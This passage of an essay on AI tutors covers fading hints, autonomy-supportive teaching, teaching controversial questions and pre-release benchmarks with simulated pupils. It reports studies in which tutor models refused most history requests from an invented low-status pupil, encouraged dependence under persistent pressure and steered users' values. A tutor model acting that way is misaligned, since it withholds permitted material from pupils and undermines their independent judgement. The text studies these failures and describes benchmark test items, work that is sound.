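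A reasonable compromise is to let the pupil ask for help whenever she likes, while the system limits the level of help she can get. The limit is probably too generous if she asks earlier in each problem as the months go by, and too strict if she keeps abandoning problems or typing nonsense.

The tutor should set this limit separately for each skill, because a pupil who can expand brackets may still struggle with fractions. It should then lower each limit as she improves. Without a rule, a tutor could easily leave the limit high permanently, because plenty of hints make lessons go more smoothly and help the pupil get more right. Lowering the limit normally causes a brief drop in her results. If they have not recovered after two or three weeks, the tutor has withdrawn help too early.

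Even at level 0, the tutor chooses the problem and marks the answer. A pupil also needs practice at deciding what to work on and whether her own answer is plausible, so the timetable should include sessions without the tutor, perhaps one in five. These will slow her progress somewhat in the short term, because she will sometimes practice a mistake for half an hour. If she does well at level 0 but skips problems or does badly when working on paper, she is still relying on something the tutor does.

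### An experiment with fact-checking

One experiment suggests that working without AI builds skill that guided work with AI does not. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, had 961 American adults judge whether claims, including recent online rumors, were true. One group received an AI system's verdict and its sources. A second group chose which checks the system should run, such as investigating a claim's source or finding the best arguments on each side, and made provisional judgments along the way. A third group checked the claims on their own, using any websites or tools they liked, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without help.

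| Group | Correct during the first session | Correct on new claims ten days later | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from AI | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Guided checking with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

Both AI groups were far ahead at first, but ten days later they did no better on new claims than people who had only read the news. Churina and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between immediate accuracy and later skill.

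In one paper, guiding people through the evidence improved their later skill no more than giving them a verdict. This result casts doubt on the idea that guiding questions alone make learners independent. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the guided version also gave a verdict at the end, so users may have done less of the judging themselves than the researchers intended. The paper also reports that these users kept their checking habits, but its measure ignores the direction of change, so users who had nearly stopped checking would also count as having kept the habit.

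The high score of the people who searched for themselves is less certain, because the researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Fewer than half returned, and they may have been the most capable. If 70% had returned, as in the other groups, the group's average would have fallen to 61% only if the additional people had got about 31% right, slightly worse than guessing among the three possible answers. So dropout alone probably does not explain the whole gap. But some of the rumors may have been better known by the time this group took part, and some members may have used a chatbot, since the instructions allowed any tool.

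The experiment also removed the AI all at once after a single session, so it does not test whether reducing the help gradually would have worked better. It is still evidence for giving people some practice without AI.

### Autonomy-supportive teaching

People gave their lowest ratings, 3.5 out of 5, to the unaided test after searching for themselves. Every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4. A pupil may similarly resent losing hints she is used to, so the tutor has to introduce the change in a way that keeps her willing to work.

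The best-studied approach to this problem is *autonomy-supportive teaching*, which means taking the learner's perspective, giving reasons and offering real choices instead of pressure. It comes from *self-determination theory*, a theory of motivation based on people's basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. Reeve and Cheon (2021), in *Autonomy-supportive teaching*, divide the approach into seven behaviors. The table gives a line that an AI tutor might use for each one.

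| Behavior | What the tutor might say |
|---|---|
| Take the student's perspective | "Which part of yesterday's work made sense, and which part didn't?" |
| Invite students to pursue their interests | "You can practice percentages with football results, shop prices or something of your own." |
| Present activities in satisfying ways, mainly through real choices | "There are two good ways to solve this. Pick one, and afterwards you can compare it with the other." |
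| Explain the reason for a request | "These five problems have no hints, so that you can find out what you can do alone." |
| Acknowledge negative feelings | "Three in a row went wrong, and it's reasonable to be annoyed about that." |
| Use inviting language | "You might want to check the second line before you go on." |
| Be patient | "Take as long as you need. You can still ask for a hint later." |

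Taking the student's perspective comes first because the other behaviors depend on knowing what the student thinks and wants. Inviting interests and offering choices support *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something because it is interesting. The remaining four support *internalization*, in which a student adopts somebody else's value or habit, such as double-checking her work, as her own. England's standards forbid implying that the software has feelings, and none of the lines does so. The tutor can acknowledge that a student is annoyed without claiming to know what that is like.

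Reeve and Cheon list 51 studies that tried to train people in this style, 38 of them controlled experiments with teachers. Students noticed the intended change in 35 of the 37 experiments where researchers asked them, and classroom observers noticed it in all 21 that used observers. The effects were often large, but their size depended on who was judging. In one experiment, observers measured a change of 2.79 SD in how teachers taught, while students' ratings changed by 0.70 SD. Two follow-up studies found teachers still using the style 12 and 15 months later.

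Those effect sizes describe how much the teachers changed. For an AI tutor, the effects on students matter more, because a developer can alter the tutor's style with a new prompt. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of self-determination-theory-based interventions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of educational programs based on the same theory, excluding physical education, the setting for most of the earlier experiments. In studies with a comparison group, the interventions raised students' sense of autonomy by 1.14 SD, sense of competence by 0.48 SD and intrinsic motivation by 0.58 SD. In studies that only compared students before and after, the sense of autonomy rose by 0.19 SD, so 1.14 SD may not be typical.

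*Learning how to become an autonomy-supportive teacher begins with perspective taking* (Reeve and Cheon, 2024) reports a year-long trial that randomly assigned 28 physical education teachers in Seoul to an eight-hour workshop or no training. Their 1,566 students were 13 years old on average. Two months into the year, students rated the trained teachers 0.37 points higher than the untrained teachers, on a seven-point scale, for asking what students wanted and listening to the answers. At the end of the year, the trained teachers' students also reported that the class satisfied their psychological needs better and frustrated those needs less. Students supplied all the ratings, including those of the teaching.

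Teachers can support students' autonomy and still guide them. *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom* (Patzak and Zhang, 2025) combined 94 studies and found that teachers who gave more autonomy support also tended to provide more structure, such as guidance, clear expectations and feedback, with an average correlation of 0.53. The correlation was 0.59 when students did the rating and 0.36 when observers did, so part of it may come from students rating teachers they like highly on everything. It was also weaker in elementary schools, at 0.29.

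Seventy-eight of the 94 studies measured everything at one time, so they cannot show that autonomy support and structure work better together, but they do show that the two are compatible in practice. For example, a tutor can set a firm limit on hints and still let the pupil choose the order of the problems.

This research mostly measures whether students feel that they have a choice and want to do the work, which is an important limit for anyone concerned with independent judgment. A few experiments also recorded achievement or behavior, but none used students' ability to reach and defend a conclusion without the teacher as a main outcome. Patzak and Zhang note that autonomy in this sense differs from independence, since an autonomous student may freely choose to rely on others. The boy who gets every essay outline from his tutor might therefore score very well on autonomy.

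One item in the Seoul questionnaire was "In this class, I can decide which activities I want to do." Rousseau's Emile would have agreed strongly, because his tutor made sure that he felt free. Internalization also carries a risk. It is welcome when a pupil comes to value checking her work, but a tutor could use the same gentle manner to make her adopt its opinions. Autonomy-supportive teaching is therefore a good way to make demanding practice acceptable, but a pupil's independence needs to be tested separately.

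### One algebra learner at weeks 1, 10 and 40

The following example uses a rule that no trial has tested. For each skill, the tutor regularly sets a block of ten problems without hints. If the pupil solves at least eight, the tutor lowers her maximum help level by one. If she fails three in a row, the tutor raises it by one and starts a new block.

The rule leads to few serious mistakes. In one block, a pupil who can solve only half of such problems has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right and about a 51% chance of failing three in a row. A pupil who can solve 80% has about a 68% chance of getting eight or more right and about a 5% chance of failing three in a row. She will sometimes have to wait an extra block but will seldom get more help than she needs. The tutor must count complete blocks, because accepting eight successes in any ten consecutive problems would give a weak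 pupil many more chances to pass by luck.

In week 1, a twelve-year-old girl starts on equations such as 3*x* + 5 = 20 with help up to level 4. When she tries and cannot begin, the tutor subtracts 5 from both sides, writes 3*x* = 15 and asks what comes next. She finds *x* = 5, but then fails three problems in a row without hints. Level 4 is the highest limit, so the tutor works through more first steps with her and gives her another block of problems without hints a few days later.

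**Week 10.** She has passed two blocks on equations with brackets, so the limit for that skill is now level 2. On 4(*x* − 2) = 2*x* + 10, she forgets to multiply the 2 by 4 and gets *x* = 6. The tutor suggests putting 6 back into the equation, and she finds that the left side is 16 and the right side 22. She still can't see why, so she asks for the next hint. The tutor reminds her that the 4 multiplies everything inside the brackets, and she reaches the correct answer, 9.

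The next block includes equations with negative numbers in front of the brackets. She fails three in a row, and the limit returns to level 3. The tutor tells her that these equations are harder, so more help is available for now. Two weeks later she solves nine out of ten, and the limit goes back to level 2.

In week 40, she works on all of these equations at level 0 and is about to start *simultaneous equations*, which have two unknowns. She spends the first session with a textbook and no tutor, because going straight back to level 4 would give her no practice at starting a topic on her own. She works out from an example how to solve *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4, getting *x* = 7 and *y* = 3. When she can't solve the next pair, she writes down the line where she got stuck. The next day the tutor starts from her note and gives help up to level 2.

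The most informative measure over the year may be how long she takes to get from her first lesson on each new topic to level 0. Suppose brackets took 14 weeks. If every later topic also takes 14 weeks, she is learning algebra without getting better at learning it alone, even though her record for each topic looks like a success. Later topics are often harder, so her teacher would need to compare her with other pupils before concluding that she has become dependent.

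### Weaker learners and easier tools

Reducing help might leave weaker learners behind. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started stronger gained much more than weaker pupils from a tutor that mostly asked questions. Under the rule above, a weaker pupil keeps more help for longer and regains lost help after three failures. Generous help at the start is also consistent with the Berlin experiment, in which students who knew less gained most.

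She could still spend the whole year at level 4 while her classmates learn to work alone, so the tutor should alert a teacher if she goes, say, four weeks without passing a block. Her difficulty may be with something that more algebra hints won't address, such as multiplication or reading the question. Meanwhile, the tutor can give her easier problems that she can probably solve without hints, so that she also practices working alone.

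The other common objection is that learners will use a tool that gives answers instead, and many probably will. Barron and colleagues cite a study of an AI teaching assistant that normally withheld solutions but had a "See Solution" control. Half of the 885 students used it on at least one of the three problems, and 14% used it on all three. Without it, some might have opened another chatbot.

A tutor can reduce this temptation by not being too strict. It could show the full solution to a tired pupil who has made a real attempt and used the available hints, as long as it gives her a similar problem to solve alone the next day. Explaining the reason for the limit may also help.

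A tutor can't stop a pupil from getting answers in another tab, so schools should have pupils do the hint-free problems in class. The rule for reducing help should count only those results. If it also counted homework, a pupil who copied ten answers from a chatbot would appear to have mastered the skill, and the tutor would withdraw help she still needed.

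## Teaching questions on which people disagree

An AI tutor can let a pupil work through algebra on her own because software can check her answer, but no software can check her conclusion about capital punishment. Even a small hint on that subject may convey an opinion. The developer therefore has to decide which questions the tutor should leave open before deciding how it should discuss them.

### Which questions to leave open

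The philosopher Michael Hand calls teaching *directive* if the teacher intends to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and *non-directive* if she does not. In *Reading Task*, a guide to one of Hand's articles, Aldridge (2026) warns against confusing this distinction with the one between discovery and rote learning. A teacher who only asks questions is still being directive if she intends them all to lead to one conclusion.

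Charles Bailey proposed in 1971 that a question is controversial whenever a number of people disagree about it. This *behavioral criterion* is easy to apply but too broad, since some people deny that the earth is round. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) mentions a 2014 assignment that asked Californian eighth graders to examine whether the Holocaust had happened. Bailey's criterion would permit this assignment, because Holocaust deniers exist.

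Under Robert Dearden's *epistemic criterion*, from 1981, a question is open only if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable, so disagreement alone isn't enough. Hand defends this criterion and rejects a third, the *political criterion*, under which a moral question is open if the state's commitment to basic rights and liberties favors neither answer. Hand thinks this is a sensible limit on what a state may force people to do, but not on what a school may teach. For example, a government shouldn't make anyone eat vegetables, but schools can reasonably tell pupils that vegetables are good for them.

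| Question | Public disagreement | Political values | Epistemic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did humans evolve from earlier species? | Open wherever many people reject evolution | No answer, because basic rights do not bear on biology | Settled |
| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Unclear, because both sides appeal to basic rights | Open, if each side has a reasonable case |
| Should the government raise the minimum wage? | Open | Open | Open, although parts of it are factual |

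Evolution is the easiest of the three. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarized on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, separates disputes between experts and the public from disputes among experts. Evolution is the first kind, so a tutor should teach that it happened, show the evidence and explain why many people reject it. The tutor can do this without saying whether God had any part in the process.

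The debate over raising the minimum wage involves both empirical questions and questions of values. In an interview with Kappan, the education researcher Diana Hess described a method of discussion that requires students to separate empirical questions from policy questions. Economists partly disagree about how many jobs a given increase would eliminate, but that is an empirical question. How to weigh higher pay for many workers against lost jobs for a few is a question of values, and two pupils who agreed on every number could still answer it differently. A tutor can therefore correct a pupil who misstates a study's findings and still let her decide whether to support the increase.

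The main weakness of the epistemic criterion is that somebody has to judge what is reasonable, as the case of abortion shows. Hand is confident that conscientious people have reached rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio replies that people who argue about abortion disagree about which moral reasons are good ones. Without a shared standard, he argues, the majority of educators, or the loudest, will decide which questions count as open, and the epistemic criterion will become no different from Bailey's. Dearden himself admitted that serious people can disagree about whether a question is controversial.

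Hand's own work shows how much depends on that judgment. In 2007 he examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Many religious parents would say the question is still open. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, warns that teachers risk indoctrinating students when they mistake a controversial moral standard for an uncontroversial one.

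Leaving a settled question open can also do harm. Hand argues that pupils whose teacher stays neutral wherever people disagree will conclude that consensus matters more than evidence. Warnick and Smith doubt this, because pupils may just think the teacher wants them to work out the answer. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, accepts their objection and offers a better reason. He imagines a doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer but has never told a patient who smokes, because the patient never asked. When a mistaken belief could do serious damage, people who know the truth have a duty to volunteer it.

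A developer could combine these arguments into a rule that, in doubtful cases, the tutor leaves the question open unless a wrong answer would seriously harm the pupil or somebody else. The tutor would tell a pupil plainly that vaccines don't cause autism, but would not tell her whether abortion is wrong. The developer should publish a list of the questions it treats as settled, with its reasons, and have people with opposing politics review the list.

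### Whether the tutor should have a view

Kelly (1986), in *Discussing Controversial Issues*, describes four stances a teacher can take. *Exclusive neutrality* means keeping controversial questions out of the classroom. *Exclusive partiality* means promoting one side without giving the others a fair hearing. *Neutral impartiality* means giving every side a fair hearing without revealing one's own view, and *committed impartiality* means giving the same fair hearing but also saying what one thinks. Kelly considered committed impartiality the most defensible, but most teachers seem to disagree. *Social Studies Teachers' Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* (2006) reports that twelve teachers in a rural American county generally rejected sharing their own views.

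Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied American high schools between 2005 and 2009, in a project that included 1,001 students (Michigan Public, 2015). *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2023) reports that 79% of the 518 students who answered one survey question thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions. In interviews, students who liked hearing their teachers' views still objected strongly to teachers who pushed them. About half of the 35 teachers surveyed worried that sharing a view would influence students. These figures show what students and teachers find acceptable, not whether hearing a teacher's view changes anyone's mind.

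Students in mostly lecture classes were more in favor of teachers disclosing their opinions than students in classes with a lot of discussion. McAvoy suggests that the teacher's opinion matters less once students feel the discussion is theirs. A pupil alone with an AI tutor has no classmates to take over the discussion, so the tutor's opinion would probably matter more.

Hess and McAvoy also found that students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher had shared a view. They blame this partly on *political seepage*. In McAvoy's example, an economics teacher remarks during a lecture that all the indicators improved under President Obama and that anyone who says otherwise doesn't know what they're talking about. She believes she is stating a fact, and some students write it down as one, but Republican students may hear bias.

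McAvoy discusses teachers who wear campaign buttons to school. A teacher wearing a Hillary Clinton button expresses one view among many if her colleagues wear different buttons, but if every teacher wore the same one, the school itself would seem to have taken a side. An AI tutor that expressed an opinion on the election would be like a school where every teacher wore the same button, but with millions of pupils.

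Committed impartiality also loses much of its purpose when the tutor is an AI. A teacher who discloses her view can show pupils how a citizen holds a conviction and still listens to opponents. A language model has no vote and has never had to live with the results of an election, so neutral impartiality is the better default for an AI tutor on open questions.

A tutor that never states an opinion may still be partial. In EdCan's *Impartiality Without Illusions*, Bruce Maxwell points out that a silent teacher can steer a discussion through framing, emphasis and the choice of material. Tillson gives smaller examples, such as saying "that's right" to one student and raising an eyebrow at another. An AI tutor could do the same by writing "Great point!" after one opinion and "Have you considered the other side?" after the opposite one.

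Unlike a teacher who withholds her opinion, a company may not know its model's slant, because some of it comes from decisions that nobody thought of as political. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined automatic filters meant to remove unsuitable text from training data. The filters disproportionately flagged text that mentioned certain groups, including transgender people, women and Central Americans. Human reviewers would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text.

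Giving each side equal space would not fully correct such gaps. In *Shifting Out of "Neutral"*, Deirdre Kelly and Minnes Brandes (2001) criticize the idea of the teacher as a neutral referee because it assumes that all views compete on equal terms. If a model was trained on a thousand speeches by mill owners and three letters by mill workers, its case for the workers may be as long as its case for the owners but much less convincing.

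### Refusing and simplifying

A company could try to avoid the problem by making its tutor refuse controversial questions, a policy called exclusive neutrality. *Teaching Controversy* defends a similar policy for human teachers, arguing that discussing such questions is likely to worsen tensions in classrooms and communities where people have different backgrounds and opinions. That argument is weaker for a tutor with one pupil, because there are no classmates in the conversation to argue with. A refusal also influences what the pupil learns, especially if other pupils get an answer.

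Popovici, Ionascu and Dumitran, in *The Paternalistic Filter*, tested this with the Romanian Revolution of December 1989, which overthrew the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu. People still dispute how far it was a popular uprising and how far a coup by insiders. The researchers collected 1,800 replies from four models set up as history tutors. According to the accompanying *Anonymized Dataset* (2026), the models were GPT-OSS, LLaMA, DeepSeek and Kimi K2, and their instructions described one of five pupils: baseline, Roma, Hungarian, of high social standing, or of low social standing. The prompts asked for a general explanation, causes and consequences, or a justification score from 1 to 10.

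Models with strong safety training refused 76.7% of requests from the low-status pupil. Disadvantaged pupils also saw about a third as much of the geopolitical side of the story, including the coup theory. LLaMA's ratio of victimhood words to political words was five times as high for the Roma pupil as for the elite pupil.

The pupils were invented, and the instructions explicitly stated their background, so a tutor given only a pupil's algebra scores might treat everyone alike. Word ratios are also a crude measure, because an account written for a Roma pupil might reasonably include more about discrimination. The refusals are harder to excuse. A pupil who is told only about the uprising, or gets no answer, cannot weigh the two explanations, even though the tutor never argued for either.

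Developers can reduce this risk by keeping ethnicity and family income out of the tutor's record. The tutor should also simplify the wording for a weaker reader without dropping any of the explanations. "Some people think army officers and party officials planned it" is easy enough for most twelve-year-olds.

### Warning pupils about bias

If a company finds a slant it can't remove, honesty seems to require telling pupils. An experiment with adults suggests that doing so may make the AI less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view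 without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, a random quarter of the participants saw no warning. A second quarter read an even-handed warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them. A third quarter read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The last quarter read the same partisan warning along with true facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

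Without a warning, ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, the reduction was 0.86 points, which is 28% smaller (plausible range 16% to 40%). The lighter partisan warning shrank the effect by 23%, and the even-handed caution made no detectable difference. The share of people who abandoned the belief completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one.

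So distrust makes people resist a chatbot's true corrections as well as its slant. People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, which a teacher might welcome. But ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. Some of the resistance may also have been reasonable, because one of the six "misconceptions" was that the federal government should balance its budget as a household does, which is partly a judgment about policy.

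It would probably be better to describe a tutor's known slant narrowly. A notice such as "In our tests, this tutor's lessons on strikes gave more space to the workers' arguments" tells a pupil what to look for, whereas "This tutor is left-wing" may lead her to reject what the tutor teaches about inflation too. Nobody has compared how the two kinds of notice affect pupils.

### Techniques for open questions

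A tutor that takes no side can still require a pupil to give evidence and answer objections, whatever she ends up believing. In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory recommends that teachers guide students' inquiry instead of trying to persuade them of an answer.

A tutor can start by asking for her view before giving any arguments. She then has her own reasons to compare with the tutor's, which the boy with the essay on the atomic bombs never had. It also keeps the work hers. Yu, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in a pilot study that most students produced defensible policy arguments but did not appear to have meaningfully authored them. But people who have written down an opinion may feel they have to defend it. Asking how sure she is and what would change her mind makes it easier for her to revise her opinion later. If she knows nothing about the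 subject, she needs the basic facts first.

Next, she can try to state the best case against her view. McAvoy describes a teacher who, when students ask for his opinion on banning assault rifles, tells them to decide for themselves and asks someone from each side to give the best argument for the position they reject. An AI tutor could write that argument for her, but that would expose her to the fast supply of facts that was so persuasive in the political experiments. Living Democracy's *Managing controversial issues in the classroom* advises teachers to play devil's advocate when most of the class agrees. Because a lone pupil has no classmates to disagree with her, an AI tutor that followed this advice would oppose every pupil on every question and might push them all toward the middle. The tutor should let her write the opposing case and add only an important point she missed.

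Primary sources make a pupil less dependent on the tutor's wording. If she reads both the majority opinion and the dissent in a court case, she can see for herself what the judges argued. But whoever selects the documents can still steer her, old documents are hard to read, and a language model may invent a quotation. The tutor should therefore use a collection that teachers have checked, preferably one assembled by people who disagree about the answer.

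Consulting several models sounds like a good way to cancel out their slants, but it works only if the slants differ. Suppose that each model's slant has a typical size of *s* and that the slants of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*. The average slant of *n* models then has a typical size of

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If a single model's slant on a question is typically of size *s*, averaging the answers of three models with unrelated slants reduces it to 0.58*s*. If their slants have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has a slant of 0.93*s*, only 7% less than that of one model. Models that learned from much the same text could easily be that similar, and a pupil who sees three of them agree may take it for independent confirmation. Consulting several models is more useful when they disagree, because she can then see where to look more closely.

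In a discussion with other people, unlike one with any set of models, pupils face opponents who actually hold the views they defend and will be in class again tomorrow. But in a town where nearly everyone votes the same way, classmates may be more one-sided than the AI tutor, and a pupil with an unpopular opinion may say nothing. Teachers find these discussions difficult too. In *Discussing Politics in Polarized Times* (McAvoy and colleagues, 2024), one teacher says that as a novice she often avoided political discussions for fear of losing control, and that after 18 years she worries about which topics parents will accept. The tutor can help by preparing pupils for the discussion and stopping before they have reached a verdict.

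### A question about a strike

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks her tutor whether the Seattle General Strike of 1919 was justified. Workers across the city stopped work for five days that February to support shipyard workers who wanted higher pay. The strike was peaceful, but the mayor treated it as an attempted revolution, and it ended without a raise for the shipyard workers. The strike is one of the two events on which GPT-4o's default summaries seemed to shift readers' opinions slightly.

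A steering reply might be: "The shipyard workers had accepted wage controls all through the war while prices rose. When they finally asked for a fair raise, the city's other workers stood by them. The strikers kept order and made sure that children had milk. The mayor threatened them with troops. What does this tell you about why workers need to stick together?" Apart from the word "fair", the individual sentences are hard to fault, but every fact favors the strikers, and the question at the end assumes that the learner agrees.

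An evasive tutor might reply, "People have different opinions about the strike, and this tutor can't take sides. Would you like to go back to the timeline?" This avoids pushing her toward either answer, but withholds undisputed facts, such as whether the strikers were violent. She may conclude that the question is a matter of taste, or ask another chatbot.

A better reply begins: "Historians agree on the main events, but people still disagree about whether the strike was right. From what you've read so far, do you think it was justified, and what is your main reason?" She says it was justified because the shipyard workers were underpaid. The tutor replies: "That could explain why the shipyard workers stopped work. But many strikers didn't work in the shipyards, and some had contracts with employers who had no part in the dispute. Does your reason cover them too?"

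She isn't sure. The tutor gives her a union newspaper's editorial announcing the strike and the mayor's proclamation against it, and asks her to write the strongest case against her view. She writes that people who had nothing to do with the shipyards lost pay and had no trams to ride. When she asks what the tutor thinks, it replies, "I teach a lot of people, so I don't take sides on questions like this one. Which fact would change your mind? Bring that to the class discussion on Thursday."

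The better reply separates what historians know from what she has to judge, and it makes her give a reason before she sees the tutor's material. The tutor should question the opposite answer in the same way. If she had said that the strike was wrong because it shut down the city, the tutor should have pointed out that the strikers kept hospitals supplied and asked whether that weakened her reason. A tutor that questioned only the pupils who supported the strike would be steering them as much as the first reply does, and nobody could detect this from a single conversation.

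## Testing the tutor before release

To find out whether a tutor questions supporters and opponents of the Seattle strike equally hard, a developer needs many conversations that differ only in the pupil's opinion. Collecting them from real pupils would take months, and if the tutor is slanted, it would be teaching those pupils in the meantime. A language model that plays the pupil can produce thousands of conversations before any real pupil uses the tutor.

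Tests before release can show whether the tutor solves problems for pupils, gives in when they insist on a mistake, or changes a history lesson to suit their background.

### From scenarios to scores

Each scenario should test one requirement. If the tutor must not outline an essay before the pupil has tried, the scenario describes a pupil who wants an outline, why she wants it, and how she reacts if the tutor refuses.

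For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios for 809 criteria of good and bad AI behavior and ran 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten models. They fixed what the simulated user would do at certain points, such as mentioning a deadline in the third message, and let the model playing the user improvise the rest. In a sample, the rate at which repeated runs of a scenario differed in whether they covered its aims was 6.1% with these points fixed and 18.9% without.

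Language models are not very good at playing pupils. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a *competence paradox*, in which a capable model told to act like someone who half understands a subject keeps using knowledge that person would lack. Teachers in earlier research found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones, using about 2,000 online mathematics chats between human tutors and middle schoolers. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared it with the real one. With simple instructions, GPT-4.1 made the same kind of move as the real pupil, such as giving an answer, half of the time. When the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2% of the time. Models trained on real chats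 did better, but matched at most 68% of the moves and 8% of the mistakes. Matching one pupil's exact mistake is a strict test, and a simulator that fails it could still be useful if its mistakes were typical of pupils in general.

A simulated pupil can also seem real and still be a poor test. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), four education experts picked a simulator as the real student about as often as they picked actual students (41.7% against 42.1%). But how the simulated pupil reacts to different kinds of help matters more. If it answers every hint with "Oh, I get it now!", bad hints will score as well as good ones. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists unrealistic learning among five hazards of simulation. Another is circularity between the model that plays the pupil and the model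 that grades the tutor. Both may make the same mistakes about what counts as good teaching, so a developer should use models from different companies.

People can't read 48,540 conversations, so a model usually grades them against written criteria, and the developer checks a sample of its grades against teachers' judgments. The grader in ImpactBench agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But when five experts judged whether nine conversations contained scaffolded help, pairs of them chose the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail) only 44% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

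If experts disagree this much about a criterion, it is too vague for a model to apply. "The tutor gave the final answer before the pupil had written a step" is much easier to grade than "The tutor scaffolded the task well."

### Harm in longer tutoring conversations

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests designed for AI tutors. It defines 11 kinds of harm, divided into 48 narrower risks, most of which have nothing to do with offensive content. For example, a pupil asks whether *x* = 2 solves 3*x* + 5 = 20. A tutor that replies "No, *x* = 5" and shows all the working is correct but leaves her nothing to do. A safer tutor would ask her to put 2 into the equation and see what happens.

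The researchers started from about 500 problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For 3,135 single-turn cases, they added a line that invites bad teaching, such as a request for a shortcut. In 2,820 multi-turn cases, the simulated pupil began with an ordinary problem and pushed harder toward one of the harms over five to eight messages. Eleven models replied as the tutor, and three other models graded the replies by majority vote. Two doctoral students with teaching experience also labeled a sample, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

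Hazra and colleagues use the term "pedagogical relationship risk" for excessive trust in the AI's authority, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it. The rate of this harm rose from 17.7% in the single-turn cases to 77.8% in the multi-turn ones. Across all 11 kinds of harm, the average rate rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject, and false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

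The multi-turn cases were both longer and more provocative, because the simulated pupil kept escalating. The rise therefore shows that a persistent pupil can push these models into encouraging dependence, but not that they do so in four out of five ordinary long lessons.

Good behavior in single replies was a poor predictor of good behavior in longer conversations. In physics, GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model in the study, had the lowest rate of relationship harm in the single-turn cases, at 8.7%, and one of the highest in the multi-turn cases, at 92.9%. The other ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and stronger models have since replaced most of them. Larger models were not reliably safer. Within one family, the largest model did better than the smallest in only 17 of 33 single-turn comparisons. The tests cover only mathematics and two sciences, so they provide little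 evidence of how a tutor would handle topics such as capital punishment or a strike.

### Six behaviors that support a person's agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose assistants, not tutors, on six behaviors that help people direct their own lives. For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from simulated users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, then selected 500 that differed widely from one another. Each of 25 models answered each of the 500 once.

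Another model, o3, graded each answer by starting at ten points and deducting points for each fault on a list. On Encourage Learning, for example, it deducted seven points for giving the final answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions.

| Behavior | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Has an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
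| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph full of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, and one of them had the highest score for encouraging learning, 62.0%. But they had the lowest average score for avoiding value manipulation, 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's.

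Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately used odd values, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, to keep politics and safety rules out of the test, so the result does not show that Anthropic's models would push pupils toward a political party. A model also lost points for steering the user toward the money, which many people would consider sensible advice. The result still matters for a tutor, because some pupils have values that most people find strange. A girl from a strict religious community who wants to leave school early to work with her family might be pushed in the same way toward the conventional choice.

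The researchers also had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. The model grader agreed with the average human rating more closely than individual people agreed with the average of the others (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 versus 0.32). But the raters were online workers, so a tutor's developer would need to repeat the check with teachers.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues turned HumanAgencyBench into 40 pass-or-fail criteria and applied them to ten newer models. The models showed the desirable behaviors in 72.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8%. These figures cannot be used to judge whether models have improved since 2025, because the new test had longer conversations, simulated users who applied more pressure, and different scoring.

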